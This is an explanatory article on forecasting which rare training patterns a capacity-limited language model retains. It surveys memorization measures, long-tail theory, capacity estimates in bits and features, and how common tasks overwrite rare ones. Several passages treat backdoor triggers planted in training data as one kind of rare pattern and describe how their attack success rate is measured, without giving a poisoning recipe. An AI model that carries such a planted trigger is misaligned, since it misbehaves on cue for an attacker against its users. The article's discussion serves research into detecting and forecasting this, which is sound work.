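# Predicting Which Rare Training Patterns a Capacity-Limited Model Will Learn

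## What does it mean for a model to learn a rare pattern?

Modern AI models learn from enormous mixtures of text and images, which contain many rare patterns. A rare pattern is a fact, text, skill or rule that makes up a very small part of the training data, such as one person's phone number, a passage from an obscure book, or a secret cue planted to make the model misbehave. Some rare patterns show up in the finished model, while others leave no measurable trace. Which ones the model learns matters to people whose data was used and to anyone worried that an attacker has tampered with the data. Large training runs are also expensive, so developers would like to predict the outcome before they start one.

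### Training in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. The Pythia language models, which the research group EleutherAI built for studies of this kind, range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the data, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

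A full training run lowers the loss through many thousands of small updates called gradient steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, often hundreds or thousands, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that batch, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Because every pattern in the data shares the same parameters, a step that helps with one batch can undo some of what the model learned from an earlier one, which is called interference.

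A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through a training run. The parameters start at random values, called the initialization, and a number called the random seed determines those values. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how a model learns individual facts. They resumed training from checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, and added passages about invented people and places to the batches, up to ten times at intervals of 100 steps. The probability the model assigned to an invented fact jumped within a few steps of each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other things. These small gains accumulate if a fact recurs often enough, but a rare fact may lose each gain before the next exposure.

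### The long tail

Rare patterns matter because there are many of them. Many natural datasets roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which an item's frequency is proportional to one divided by its rank, so the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the first, and the thousandth appears a thousandth as often.

If we draw 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds of item with these frequencies, the most common kind appears about 4,400 times, the tenth about 440 times, and the thousandth four or five times. Most kinds near the bottom of the list never appear. The kinds ranked below the thousandth are called the long tail. Each is rare, but together they make up about a third of the data.

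Categories that look uniform also contain rare patterns. Images labelled "bird" show many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky, and some of those combinations occur only once.

### Three things "learned" can mean

Suppose the training data contains a passage about an invented government on Mars. A model might be able to continue the passage word for word. It might be able to supply the leader's name even when the sentence around it is worded differently. Or it might have learned something that applies well beyond the passage, such as a rule for answering a whole type of question. People say "the model learned it" in all three cases, but in experiments a model can do one of these without another.

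Verbatim reproduction has the clearest definition. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee et al., 2022) defines a string as extractable if the model outputs it exactly when prompted with some text that precedes it in the training data, choosing the most probable token at each step. If the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with the right digits, the number is extractable. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth et al., 2023) uses a 32-token prompt and requires the model to reproduce the next 32 tokens exactly.

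Extractability can both undercount and overcount memorized text. It misses stored text when the opening is too short. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of sequences from a six-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of opening and 65% with 450. Extractability also counts text that any competent model could guess. GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of the same test sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on the data completed 40%. Most of that 40% is therefore memorization in the strict sense, meaning that the model stored a particular training example rather than a rule that covers new cases.

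To test whether a model has learned a fact beyond its original wording, researchers rephrase the sentence and check whether the model still produces the right answer, or at least gives it a higher probability than before. When Chang and colleagues did this with their invented passages, the probability rose most for the exact sentence, less for a paraphrase, and least for statements that required combining several sentences of the passage. Varying the wording at each exposure almost closed the gap between the exact sentence and the paraphrase.

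To test whether a model has learned a general rule, we instead measure its accuracy on held-out cases, which are examples of the same kind that were absent from training. The clearest evidence that a model can memorize answers while gaining little or no skill comes from *Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025). They trained models of one and eight billion parameters on ordinary web text, adding book passages, biographies and benchmark questions between zero and 256 times each. On three of the benchmarks, a single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on that question. Accuracy on questions from the same benchmarks with zero copies mostly did not change, apart from small gains on one benchmark and in some settings of another. On WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, it fell.

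Facts transferred to new wording in some cases but not others. Models trained on varied paraphrases of a biography could answer new forms of question about the person's details. But a model trained on paraphrases of exam questions failed on the original questions. Transfer to new wording therefore seems to need checking case by case.

Whether a model memorizes or generalizes also depends on the task. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compared Pythia outputs on four tasks with phrases that occur together in the training data. As the models grew, they relied more on memorization only in factual question answering, and they produced more novel output in translation and mathematical reasoning.

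A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so it is a rule in this sense. It is measured by its attack success rate, the fraction of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. Since the test inputs are normally new, this is the model's held-out accuracy on the rule. A model could in principle reproduce every poisoned training document and have an attack success rate of zero, or reproduce none of them and have a rate of 100%.

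Whether a model counts as having learned a text can depend on the test used, even for the same text and model. Wei and colleagues found that, in an eight-billion-parameter model, Wikipedia passages inserted into the training data four times had measurably lower loss than passages left out. The word-for-word test showed no difference until sixteen copies.

### Why fitting one-off examples can pay

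*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that when data is long-tailed, a good training procedure should often memorize examples that resemble nothing else in the data. Textbook accounts of machine learning treat memorization as a failure to generalize, which implies that training should ignore such examples.

Feldman studies classification, where a model predicts each example's label. He treats each class as a mix of subpopulations, such as the species and viewpoints within "bird", and assumes that a model cannot do well on a subpopulation until at least one member has appeared in training. If a subpopulation appears exactly once among *n* training examples, that example may be an outlier of a kind that will almost never recur. Or the subpopulation may have a true frequency of around 1/*n*, in which case fitting the example improves accuracy on the rest of the subpopulation.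 One appearance is not enough to tell which is true. The best policy is to fit both kinds of example, because fitting an outlier barely affects accuracy, while skipping the other kind lowers it.

The argument comes with an exact price. Write α for the true frequency of an item. In the simplest version of the model, the error above the best achievable level is at least

τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the model fails to fit), where τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

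The factor (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that an item is absent from the other *n* − 1 draws, so τ₁ is the average true frequency of items that appeared once. In the Zipf example above, with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 draws, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, roughly half the naive estimate of 1/*n*, because many one-off items are very rare ones that were drawn by chance. About 17% of the draws are one-offs. With ten equally common classes, a model that fits none of the one-offs does about 7 percentage points worse than the optimum. The optimum has an error of about 15%, nearly all of it on kinds that never appeared in the data.

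How much a model gains from memorizing one-off examples depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman shows that if every item is either common or far rarer than 1/*n*, ignoring the one-offs adds almost no error, however many there are. The labels must also be hard to infer from the rest of the data, since otherwise a model can get them right without memorizing them. Even when some examples are mislabelled, fitting a one-off label is still the best choice as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, calls it unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets, which seems a fair reservation about such a simplified model.

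One consequence is directly relevant to models with limited capacity, or room to store information. Feldman calculates how much accuracy a model loses when its memorization is capped at half strength. Regularization (a penalty on complexity), model compression and privacy protections can all act as such caps. With 5,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, accuracy falls by about 1.5 points. With only 10,000 examples, it falls by 3.5. If both groups were in one dataset, the same cap would reduce accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group.

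The reasoning so far concerns labels, but a language model can also store whole texts. *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the reasoning beyond labels by describing prediction problems in which any sufficiently accurate model must encode essentially all the information in a large share of its training examples, including irrelevant details.

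### Testing the theory with and without an example

Feldman defines the memorization score of a training example as the probability that a model labels it correctly when it is in the training data, minus that probability when it is left out. A score near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it trained on it. Measuring this score by leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples.

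Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a method that takes less computation. They trained 2,000 image classifiers on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits), giving each model a random 70% of the dataset. Each example was in the training data of some models and missing from that of others, so one set of runs gave scores for every example. They also used these runs to measure how much each training image affected accuracy on each test image.

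About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had memorization scores of 0.3 or higher. Removing them all cut test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing an equal number of random examples cut it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but it is evidence against the classical view, which implies that the memorized examples should be the most dispensable part of the data.

The theory also predicts that memorizing a training image can improve accuracy on a similar, rare test image. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images in ImageNet. The pairs covered 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended strongly on a single training image. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs and retrained without the training images in those pairs. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and nearly all of that drop came from the test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

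Some of this is an artefact, because the strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or shots from one photo session, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs were more weakly linked, and most of those were images that looked alike but didn't come from the same set of photos. MNIST had only 35 pairs, as expected from a theory about tails, since its images vary little and each class has many examples.

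The method is impractical for large language models because training thousands of them is too expensive. Carlini and colleagues therefore settled for extractability, which can be measured on one model without retraining. However, extractability only measures what a finished model outputs, and isolating the effect of a training example requires comparing models trained with and without it.

### The forecasting problem

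The forecasting problem is to predict, before training, which rare patterns will be present in the model when training ends. The forecast is based on the training data, the size of the model and the training recipe, which includes the order of the data, the batch size and the number of steps. A pattern counts as present if it meets a stated measure, such as extractability from a 32-token opening or an attack success rate above some threshold. Presence is judged at the end because a model can lose a pattern during training. When Wei and colleagues inserted their texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished one-billion-parameter model no longer reproduced them.

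Forecasting how many patterns a model will learn is different from forecasting which ones. Carlini and colleagues found that within one model family, the share of extractable sequences rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. A forecaster could use this trend to estimate the share for a model of a new size, but not to predict whether a particular phone number will be extractable. Two runs might each memorize 1% of the data with no overlap, and the same forecast of the total would be right for both.

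Forecasting a model's overall loss has become routine, but predicting which specific training sequences it will learn is harder. Biderman and colleagues posed this problem in 2023 and tried using smaller models and early checkpoints as predictors, with largely negative results. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) still listed it as an open problem in *Position*.

A forecast of which patterns a model will learn may also have to give probabilities. The memorization score averages over random seeds, and if half of all runs fit an example, whether the model will learn it depends on the seed. The two kinds of mistake are also not equally serious. Biderman and colleagues had in mind an engineer who wants to keep certain sensitive texts out of a large model. A false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, but a missed warning means paying for the full model and then finding the texts inside it.

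## How much can a model store?

Whether a model still holds a rare pattern when training ends depends partly on its capacity, or how much it can store. Researchers measure capacity in two ways. One is to count the bits of information a trained model holds, which suits facts and memorized text. The other is to count features, which suits anything the model has to recognize in new inputs. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for some property of the input, such as being written in French.

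### Capacity in bits

A bit is the information in one fair coin toss. Recording a random choice among 300 universities takes log₂ 300 bits, or about 8.2. To measure a model's capacity, researchers train it on randomly generated data. They know exactly how much information this data contains, and the model cannot infer any of it from general patterns. If the model predicts the data better than chance, its parameters must hold some of that information.

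Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store using biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, which total 47.6 bits, plus a few more for the name. It then described the person in sentences whose wording varied each time the person appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of one million to 500 million parameters on between 10,000 and ten million people, and scored only the words that carry facts. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1 has stored all 8.2 bits of that fact, one that gives it a probability of one half has stored 7.2, and one that guesses at random has stored none.

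When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the fullest models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. If the facts totaled less than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned nearly all of them. With only 100 appearances per fact, maximum capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The depth and width of the network hardly affected capacity. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 after training hardly reduced it, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

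Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage using random data instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of many sizes. To measure how much a model had stored, they took the total information in the dataset and subtracted the bits still needed to encode it using the model's predictions. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of training from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

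The gap between 2 and 3.6 has at least two likely causes. The first is that Morris and colleagues credit the model with every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li credit it only with facts, even though it must also learn the sentences around them and be able to produce each fact under different wordings.

The amount of training also differs. Morris and colleagues trained for a million gradient steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so each sequence in a dataset of 16,000 appeared about 128,000 times. In a dataset of eight million, each sequence appeared only about 256 times, and one model had stored little more than half of its usual maximum by the end of training. The two teams' experiments differed in data, scoring and length of training, so we cannot tell from their results how much each contributes to the gap.

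The figure can also be much lower. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to small networks learning one random label for each short input, and found about 0.785 bits per parameter. Bits per parameter therefore depends on the model, the task and the training, so a forecaster can't assume a fixed value.

Suppose a model with one billion parameters has to memorize random records of 100 bits each. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold two billion bits, or 20 million records.

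| Type of data behind the estimate | Bits per parameter | 100-bit records in a 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, very long training | 3.6 | 36 million |
| Facts in varied wording, 1,000 appearances each | 2 | 20 million |
| Facts in varied wording, 100 appearances each | 1 | 10 million |
| Random labels | 0.785 | about 8 million |

All of these numbers are extrapolations from smaller models. Capacity rose almost linearly with the number of parameters within the range each team tested, so the extrapolation is reasonable for data of the same kind.

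### Capacity in features

Counting bits works for a list of independent records, but it tells us less about a pattern the model has to detect, because detectors in the same layer can interfere with each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this interference in a very small network.

The input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. When *S* is close to 1, the features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any given input. The network squeezes the list into a hidden layer *h* of only *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

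h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the weight matrix W is the hidden-layer direction that represents feature *i*. The offsets *b* are adjustable, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature *i*.

A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another. If the network stores more features than that, some directions overlap, and the presence of one feature produces a false signal for another. This is a form of interference. Training has to weigh the benefit of storing an extra feature against the interference it causes, and a feature can end up in one of three states:

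- It has a direction to itself, at right angles to all the others.
- It shares space with other features, in directions that overlap.
- The network drops it and has no direction for it.

Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They illustrate all three states with five features of unequal importance and a hidden layer of two dimensions. When the features are always present, the two most important each get their own dimension and the network drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features form two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the network drops the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Changes from one state to another tend to be abrupt.

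### Why rarity cuts both ways

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, have to fit into one dimension. Each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other.

The network could use the dimension for the first feature and always output zero for the second. It then makes an error whenever the second feature is present, so the expected loss is *p*. Alternatively, it could store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. If only one is present, the sign identifies it, and the ReLU sets the other feature's negative output to zero, so there is no error. If both are present, they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. This happens with probability *p*² and produces two errors, so the expected loss is 2*p*².

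When *p* is 1 in 100, dropping a feature adds 0.01 to the loss, while sharing adds 0.0002, which is fifty times less. The utility of storing a feature is how often it is needed multiplied by how much it lowers the loss when it is, so utility falls in proportion to *p*. Overlap adds to the loss when two features are present together, so this added loss falls with the square of *p*. As all the features become rarer, sharing therefore becomes more favorable relative to dropping features.

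Now suppose only one feature is rare, so that the first is present with probability *p* and the second with a much smaller probability *q*. Dropping the second adds *q* to the expected loss, and sharing adds 2*pq*. Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half, however small *q* is. In this simple case, rarity alone is not a reason to drop a feature, because the model can store it in the unused direction opposite the other one.

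A model that is short of space may drop a feature because it is rare. In the pentagon, each feature's direction partly overlaps with those of its two neighbours, so a neighbour can set off a false signal for a feature that is absent. Making a feature rarer reduces the benefit of storing it but not the number of false signals, which depends on how common its neighbours are. Elhage and colleagues started with a pentagon of five equally important features and made one of them steadily rarer. The other four moved into its space, and past a certain point the network dropped the rare feature and arranged the rest in two opposite pairs.

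Language models seem to benefit a great deal from sharing dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that these models store information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned far less than once in a million tokens. If each such person needed a separate dimension, a model would quickly run out.

### How the best allocation works

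Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this trade-off into a budget. They define the capacity that a layer spends on feature *i* as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ measures how much two directions overlap, and the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. Cᵢ is 1 for a feature whose direction overlaps with no other, 1/2 for a member of an opposite pair, 2/5 for a corner of the pentagon, and 0 for a feature that the network drops. The total over all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions, and the five corners of the pentagon, which lie in two dimensions, add up to exactly 2.

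Scherlis and colleagues define a feature's marginal loss reduction as how much the loss would fall if the feature received slightly more capacity. At the best allocation, every partly stored feature has the same marginal loss reduction, λ. If one had a higher value than another, moving some capacity to it from the other would lower the loss. A fully stored feature has a marginal loss reduction of at least λ, but it already has all the capacity it can use. A dropped feature has one of at most λ, so even its first bit of capacity would lower the loss no more than the same amount used elsewhere.

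This rule holds for any layer in which extra capacity never raises the loss and every division of the budget is possible. To get thresholds, Scherlis and colleagues solved a toy model whose task is to compute a weighted sum of squared inputs, Σ vᵢxᵢ². The features are equally rare and differ only in their importance vᵢ. The best network drops a feature if vᵢ is below 2λ/(*k* − 1), stores it fully if vᵢ is above λ, and stores it partially in between. Here *k* is the kurtosis, a measure of how much of a feature's variation comes from occasional large values, and it grows as 1/*p* as features become rarer. If *k* is 3 or less, the network either stores a feature fully or drops it.

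For features that take uniformly distributed values when present, *k* is 1.8/*p*. If they are present 10% of the time, the most important partly stored feature can matter about 8.5 times as much as the least important one. If they are present 1% of the time, it can matter about 90 times as much.

The same equations show how a layer's size affects which features it stores. Suppose six features are each present 10% of the time, and five are equally important. With three dimensions, the best network drops the sixth feature if it is less than 18% as important as each of the others. With five dimensions, the cutoff falls to 12%, so a larger layer can store less important features. These cutoffs don't describe how features and tasks compete during training.

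This rule describes the best possible allocation, which training may not find. For some of their small networks, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 copies and kept the one with the lowest loss.

### What capacity means in a deep network

These toy models have one hidden layer and features that the researchers chose. It is less clear what capacity means for a deep network trained on real data. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers call capacity, and these limit different things.

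The measure Cᵢ describes the geometry of directions within a layer. It does not measure how accurately the rest of the network can read a feature, or whether the network uses it. The number of readable features also depends on how they are read. In the example with two features in one dimension, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare, but the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare they are.

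For certain families of yes-or-no features, a layer can represent far more features than a network of the same width can compute. The limit on computation matters for a backdoor because the model has to compute from the input whether the trigger is present.

A layer's width limits the number of bits it can hold only if we assume a limit on how finely the network can distinguish values. With unlimited precision, a single number could encode any amount of information.

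Researchers do not know a real network's features in advance and have to estimate them from its activity. Some concepts appear to take up several dimensions or a curved surface instead of one direction. The theory does not yet convert features into bits or add up capacity across layers to give a total for the whole network. The toy models explain why a bigger network should keep rarer features, but we cannot use them to determine whether a particular language model has room for a particular feature.

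### The size and time needed to memorize random labels

To memorize data, a model needs enough training time as well as enough capacity. Song and Ye measured how many passes through the data their small networks needed to memorize random labels. The number depended almost entirely on *f*, the share of the network's capacity that the data would take up. Between about 2% and 51% of capacity, it was roughly 12 × e^(11.1*f*). Data that filled a tenth of the capacity took about 37 passes, and data that filled half of it took about 3,100. A network can therefore run out of training time long before its capacity is full. The formula also fits the earlier observation that larger models memorize faster, since the same data takes up a smaller share of a larger model's capacity.

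In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) replaced the labels on up to 50,000 small photographs in ten classes with random ones, then trained networks of eight widths for at most 100 passes through the data. The width needed to memorize the labels grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images, so sixteen times as many images needed a network about three times as wide. Such a network has about nine times as many parameters, because the number of parameters in these networks grows roughly with the square of the width.

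A fixed number of bits per parameter would give a power of 0.5, so the result is fairly close to what the bit-counting experiments suggest. When Attri and Guth replaced the photographs with random pixels, the power rose to between 0.5 and 0.7. Training was limited to 100 passes, though, so these figures measure what a network can memorize in that time, which may be less than the most it could hold.

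More surprisingly, they found that adding more randomly labelled images to the training set of a fixed-size network reduced the number of times each image had to appear. One might have expected the opposite, because the labels have nothing in common and all compete for the same parameters. The number of passes needed to get 95% of the labels right followed *a* + *b*/*n*, where *n* is the number of images. For random labels, *a* was 34.7 and *b* was around 75,000, which gives about 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000.

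This does not contradict Song and Ye, because the network was far from full. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain only about 166,000 bits, and the network had millions of parameters. Multiplying the formula by *n* gives the total number of presentations, which is about 35 per image plus a fixed 75,000. The fixed part is about 700 gradient steps, regardless of the size of the dataset. It was almost the same for true labels and for random pixels, so it may be the time a new network needs to start learning.

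Attri and Guth do not identify the cause. They ran each setting only once, and the benefit disappeared for the larger sets of random pixels when they raised the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each update) along with the dataset size. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every added example makes the others harder to memorize.

### Frontier models have a limit too

Training data has grown along with models, so even very large models don't have room for all of it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model, released in 2024, with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. A model with a trillion parameters could store about a quarter of a bit per token of the same data. Both figures assume that the model uses all its capacity to memorize text,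 leaving none for grammar or skills.

Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text with all duplicates removed. They found that models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to rely on general patterns instead. When the dataset was large enough, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen.

Facts take up much less space than the text that contains them, so perhaps a large model could at least store all the facts. Estimates of how large it would need to be vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that seven billion parameters would be enough for the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which they believe comes to less than 14 billion bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public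 database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate also assumes that each fact appears about 1,000 times. Rare facts appear less often, and they share the training data with much other text. In one of their experiments, each useful fact appeared 100 times but seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, and the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. At that rate, the model with one billion parameters would hold about 500,000 of the 100-bit records instead of ten million. Even when each useful fact appeared 1,000 times among the same share of junk, capacity was still lower by a factor of 1.3 than with 100 appearances and no junk.

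## Why do small models drop rare patterns that large models keep?

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, attribute which patterns a model with limited capacity leaves out to the mixture of tasks in its training data. They argue that a small model uses its capacity for the patterns that lower the loss most, and that training on common patterns keeps overwriting what it learns about rare ones. They derived both claims for a small linear network, then tested them on language models with up to four billion parameters.

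### Ranking features by utility

Each of the small network's training examples belongs to one of several tasks. The input is a list of random numbers, and each task is to compute certain weighted sums of them. Each weighted sum is a feature, and no two tasks share a feature. A feature's strength is the error that results from ignoring it. An encoder shared by all tasks reduces the input to *N* numbers, where *N* is the encoder's width. Each task has its own decoder, which computes the answer from those *N* numbers.

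If a task makes up a share *p* of the training data, a feature of strength *s* has utility

u = p × s

A feature's utility is how much the average loss rises if the encoder leaves the feature out. The total loss is therefore the sum of all the utilities minus the utility the encoder captures. Because the network is linear, it cannot use superposition to fit extra features. The capacity budget applies here too, so the fractions of features the encoder captures can add up to no more than *N*. Huang and colleagues prove that the best encoder keeps the *N* features with the highest utility.

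Suppose that tasks A, B and C make up 80%, 19% and 1% of the data, and that each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first feature of C has a utility of 0.01. Eight features of A have a higher utility (the eighth has 0.80/64 = 0.0125, the ninth 0.80/81 ≈ 0.0099), as do four features of B (the fourth has 0.19/16 ≈ 0.0119, the fifth 0.19/25 = 0.0076). The model learns these twelve features first, so it learns C's first feature only once its width reaches 13.

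An encoder of width 12 captures none of task C's signal, although one of its twelve dimensions could explain 61% of it. The encoder captures C's first feature at width 13 and its second only at width 27.

The table shows how the width needed for C's first feature changes with C's share of the data, if the ratio of A to B stays fixed.

| Share of task C | Features that outrank its first one | Width at which it enters |
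|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 10 |
| 1% | 12 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 41 | 42 |
| 0.01% | 132 | 133 |

If a task becomes a hundred times rarer, the encoder must be about ten times as wide to learn it. This relationship depends on how quickly the strengths of the common tasks' features fall. If they fell more slowly, more of those features would outrank the rare one.

Huang and colleagues trained networks of many widths on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the losses closely matched those calculated from the ranking. In one mixture, the rarest task made up 0.25% of the examples, and only the wider networks learned it. The team also tried a simpler version with one feature per task. According to the ranking, an encoder of width *N* should then learn exactly the *N* most common tasks. The results matched this prediction to within the spacing of the widths they tested.

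More training did not help the narrow networks. The team extended runs at six widths from 100,000 steps to a million, and the networks did no better on the tasks they had not fitted by 100,000 steps.

Earlier, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that if networks learn skills in order of how often they are used, loss should fall with model size roughly as researchers observe. Utility also accounts for the strength of each feature, which can change the order. In another set of runs, Huang and colleagues made the common tasks simple, with most of their signal in two directions, and spread the rarest task's signal over about twelve. Frequency alone no longer predicted what the network kept, but the ranking by utility still matched the losses. The rarest task's third feature entered before the later features of some more common tasks because those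 later features were very weak.

### How common tasks overwrite a rare one

The ranking describes the best encoder but does not explain how training finds it. Rare tasks appear no more often when training a wide network than a narrow one, so the wide network also needs some way to build up a signal from occasional examples.

In this network, a task changes the encoder only through the part of its signal that the encoder does not yet capture. Huang and colleagues call this part the residual. They show that the combined gradient of the common tasks, which measures how hard they push on the encoder, is never larger than

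2 √(u₁ × δ)

where u₁ is the highest utility among the common features and δ is the total utility of the common features that the encoder is missing. In the example with three tasks, the best encoder for A and B leaves δ at about 0.14 at width 12 and 0.036 at width 48. The upper limit on their push is therefore about half as large in the wider network.

This is only an upper limit. Once a narrow encoder reaches the best solution for the common tasks, their average gradient on it is also zero. Whether it learns the rare task depends on what happens after a rare-task example moves it away from that solution.

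Take an encoder that is ideal for the common tasks, and let u_N be the utility of the weakest common feature it holds. Now rotate the direction that holds this feature by an angle θ towards a rare feature with utility u_r. The encoder keeps a fraction cos²θ of the common feature and gains a fraction sin²θ of the rare one, so the loss changes by

(u_N − u_r) × sin²θ

If u_N is larger than u_r, any rotation raises the loss, and further training reverses it. If u_r is larger, rotation lowers the loss, and training continues it until the rare feature has replaced the common one. The critical width is the smallest *N* at which the rare feature can replace the common one. In the example, the weakest common feature has a utility of 0.0119 at width 12 and 0.0099 at width 13, and the rare feature has a utility of 0.01. The critical width is therefore 13, which matches the prediction from the ranking.

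A model just past the critical width may still learn the rare feature slowly. Early in training, the feature grows at a rate proportional to u_r − u_N. This difference is about 0.0001 at width 13 and 0.002 at width 14, so early growth is about sixteen times as fast at width 14. A short training run could therefore miss a feature that a longer run at the same width would learn.

The formula assumes that rare and common examples arrive in a steady blend. In practice there are gaps between rare examples, during which the common tasks act alone. Huang and colleagues work out the simplest case, a single neuron and two tasks. A rare example turns the neuron slightly towards the rare task. After *G* steps on the common task, the fraction of this small turn that remains is about

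e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, about 82% remains after 100 steps and 14% after 1,000. If the next rare example comes too late, the neuron has to start again from almost nothing. The authors call this an update-and-forget loop.

The same calculation for a wider encoder gives e^(−2ηu_N G), because the pull back towards the common solution is proportional to the utility of the feature that the rotation displaces. In the example with three tasks, u_N is sixteen times smaller at width 48 than at width 12, so the trace of a rare example should last about sixteen times as long. The wider network loses less of the signal from each rare example before the next one arrives, although the signal is no stronger to begin with.

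### Changing the gap but not the frequency

To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues separated how often a rare task appears from how long the network goes without it. They withheld the rare task for *G* steps, then put a block of its examples into a single batch. They made the block larger for longer gaps, so the total number of rare examples stayed the same. For a task that makes up 6 in every 10,000 examples, with a batch size of 512, the block is about 20 examples after a gap of 64 steps and about 390 after a gap of 1,280.

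The longer the gap, the less of the rare task the encoder retained at the end of training, so the total was not all that mattered. This held at every width tested between 32 and 256, but the decline was much steeper in the narrow networks. The training curves show why. After each block, a narrow network briefly captured some of the rare task, then lost nearly all of it before the next block, while a wide network kept enough of each gain to build on. Networks of medium width learned the task when the gaps were short and failed when they were long.

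This is the most direct evidence for the overwriting mechanism, because all the runs compared have the same total number of rare examples. It also means a forecast based only on a pattern's share of the data can be wrong if the pattern arrives in bursts.

### A test in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models from scratch at five sizes, which they label 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B (M for million parameters, B for billion). The models trained for about 50,000 steps on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of text. The team inserted into this text examples of a task that was unlikely to occur there naturally.

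They used two such tasks. For both, they chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example consists of two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two arbitrary words, depending on whether the first token's value is lower than the second's. In the addition task, the answer is the token whose value equals the sum of the two, starting again from 0 after 99. For each task, they trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and held out the other half for testing.

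The inserted examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches, which the paper reports as 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Even the lowest frequency yields about 5,000 examples over 50,000 steps, an average of one per training pair. At one example per batch, each pair appears about ten times.

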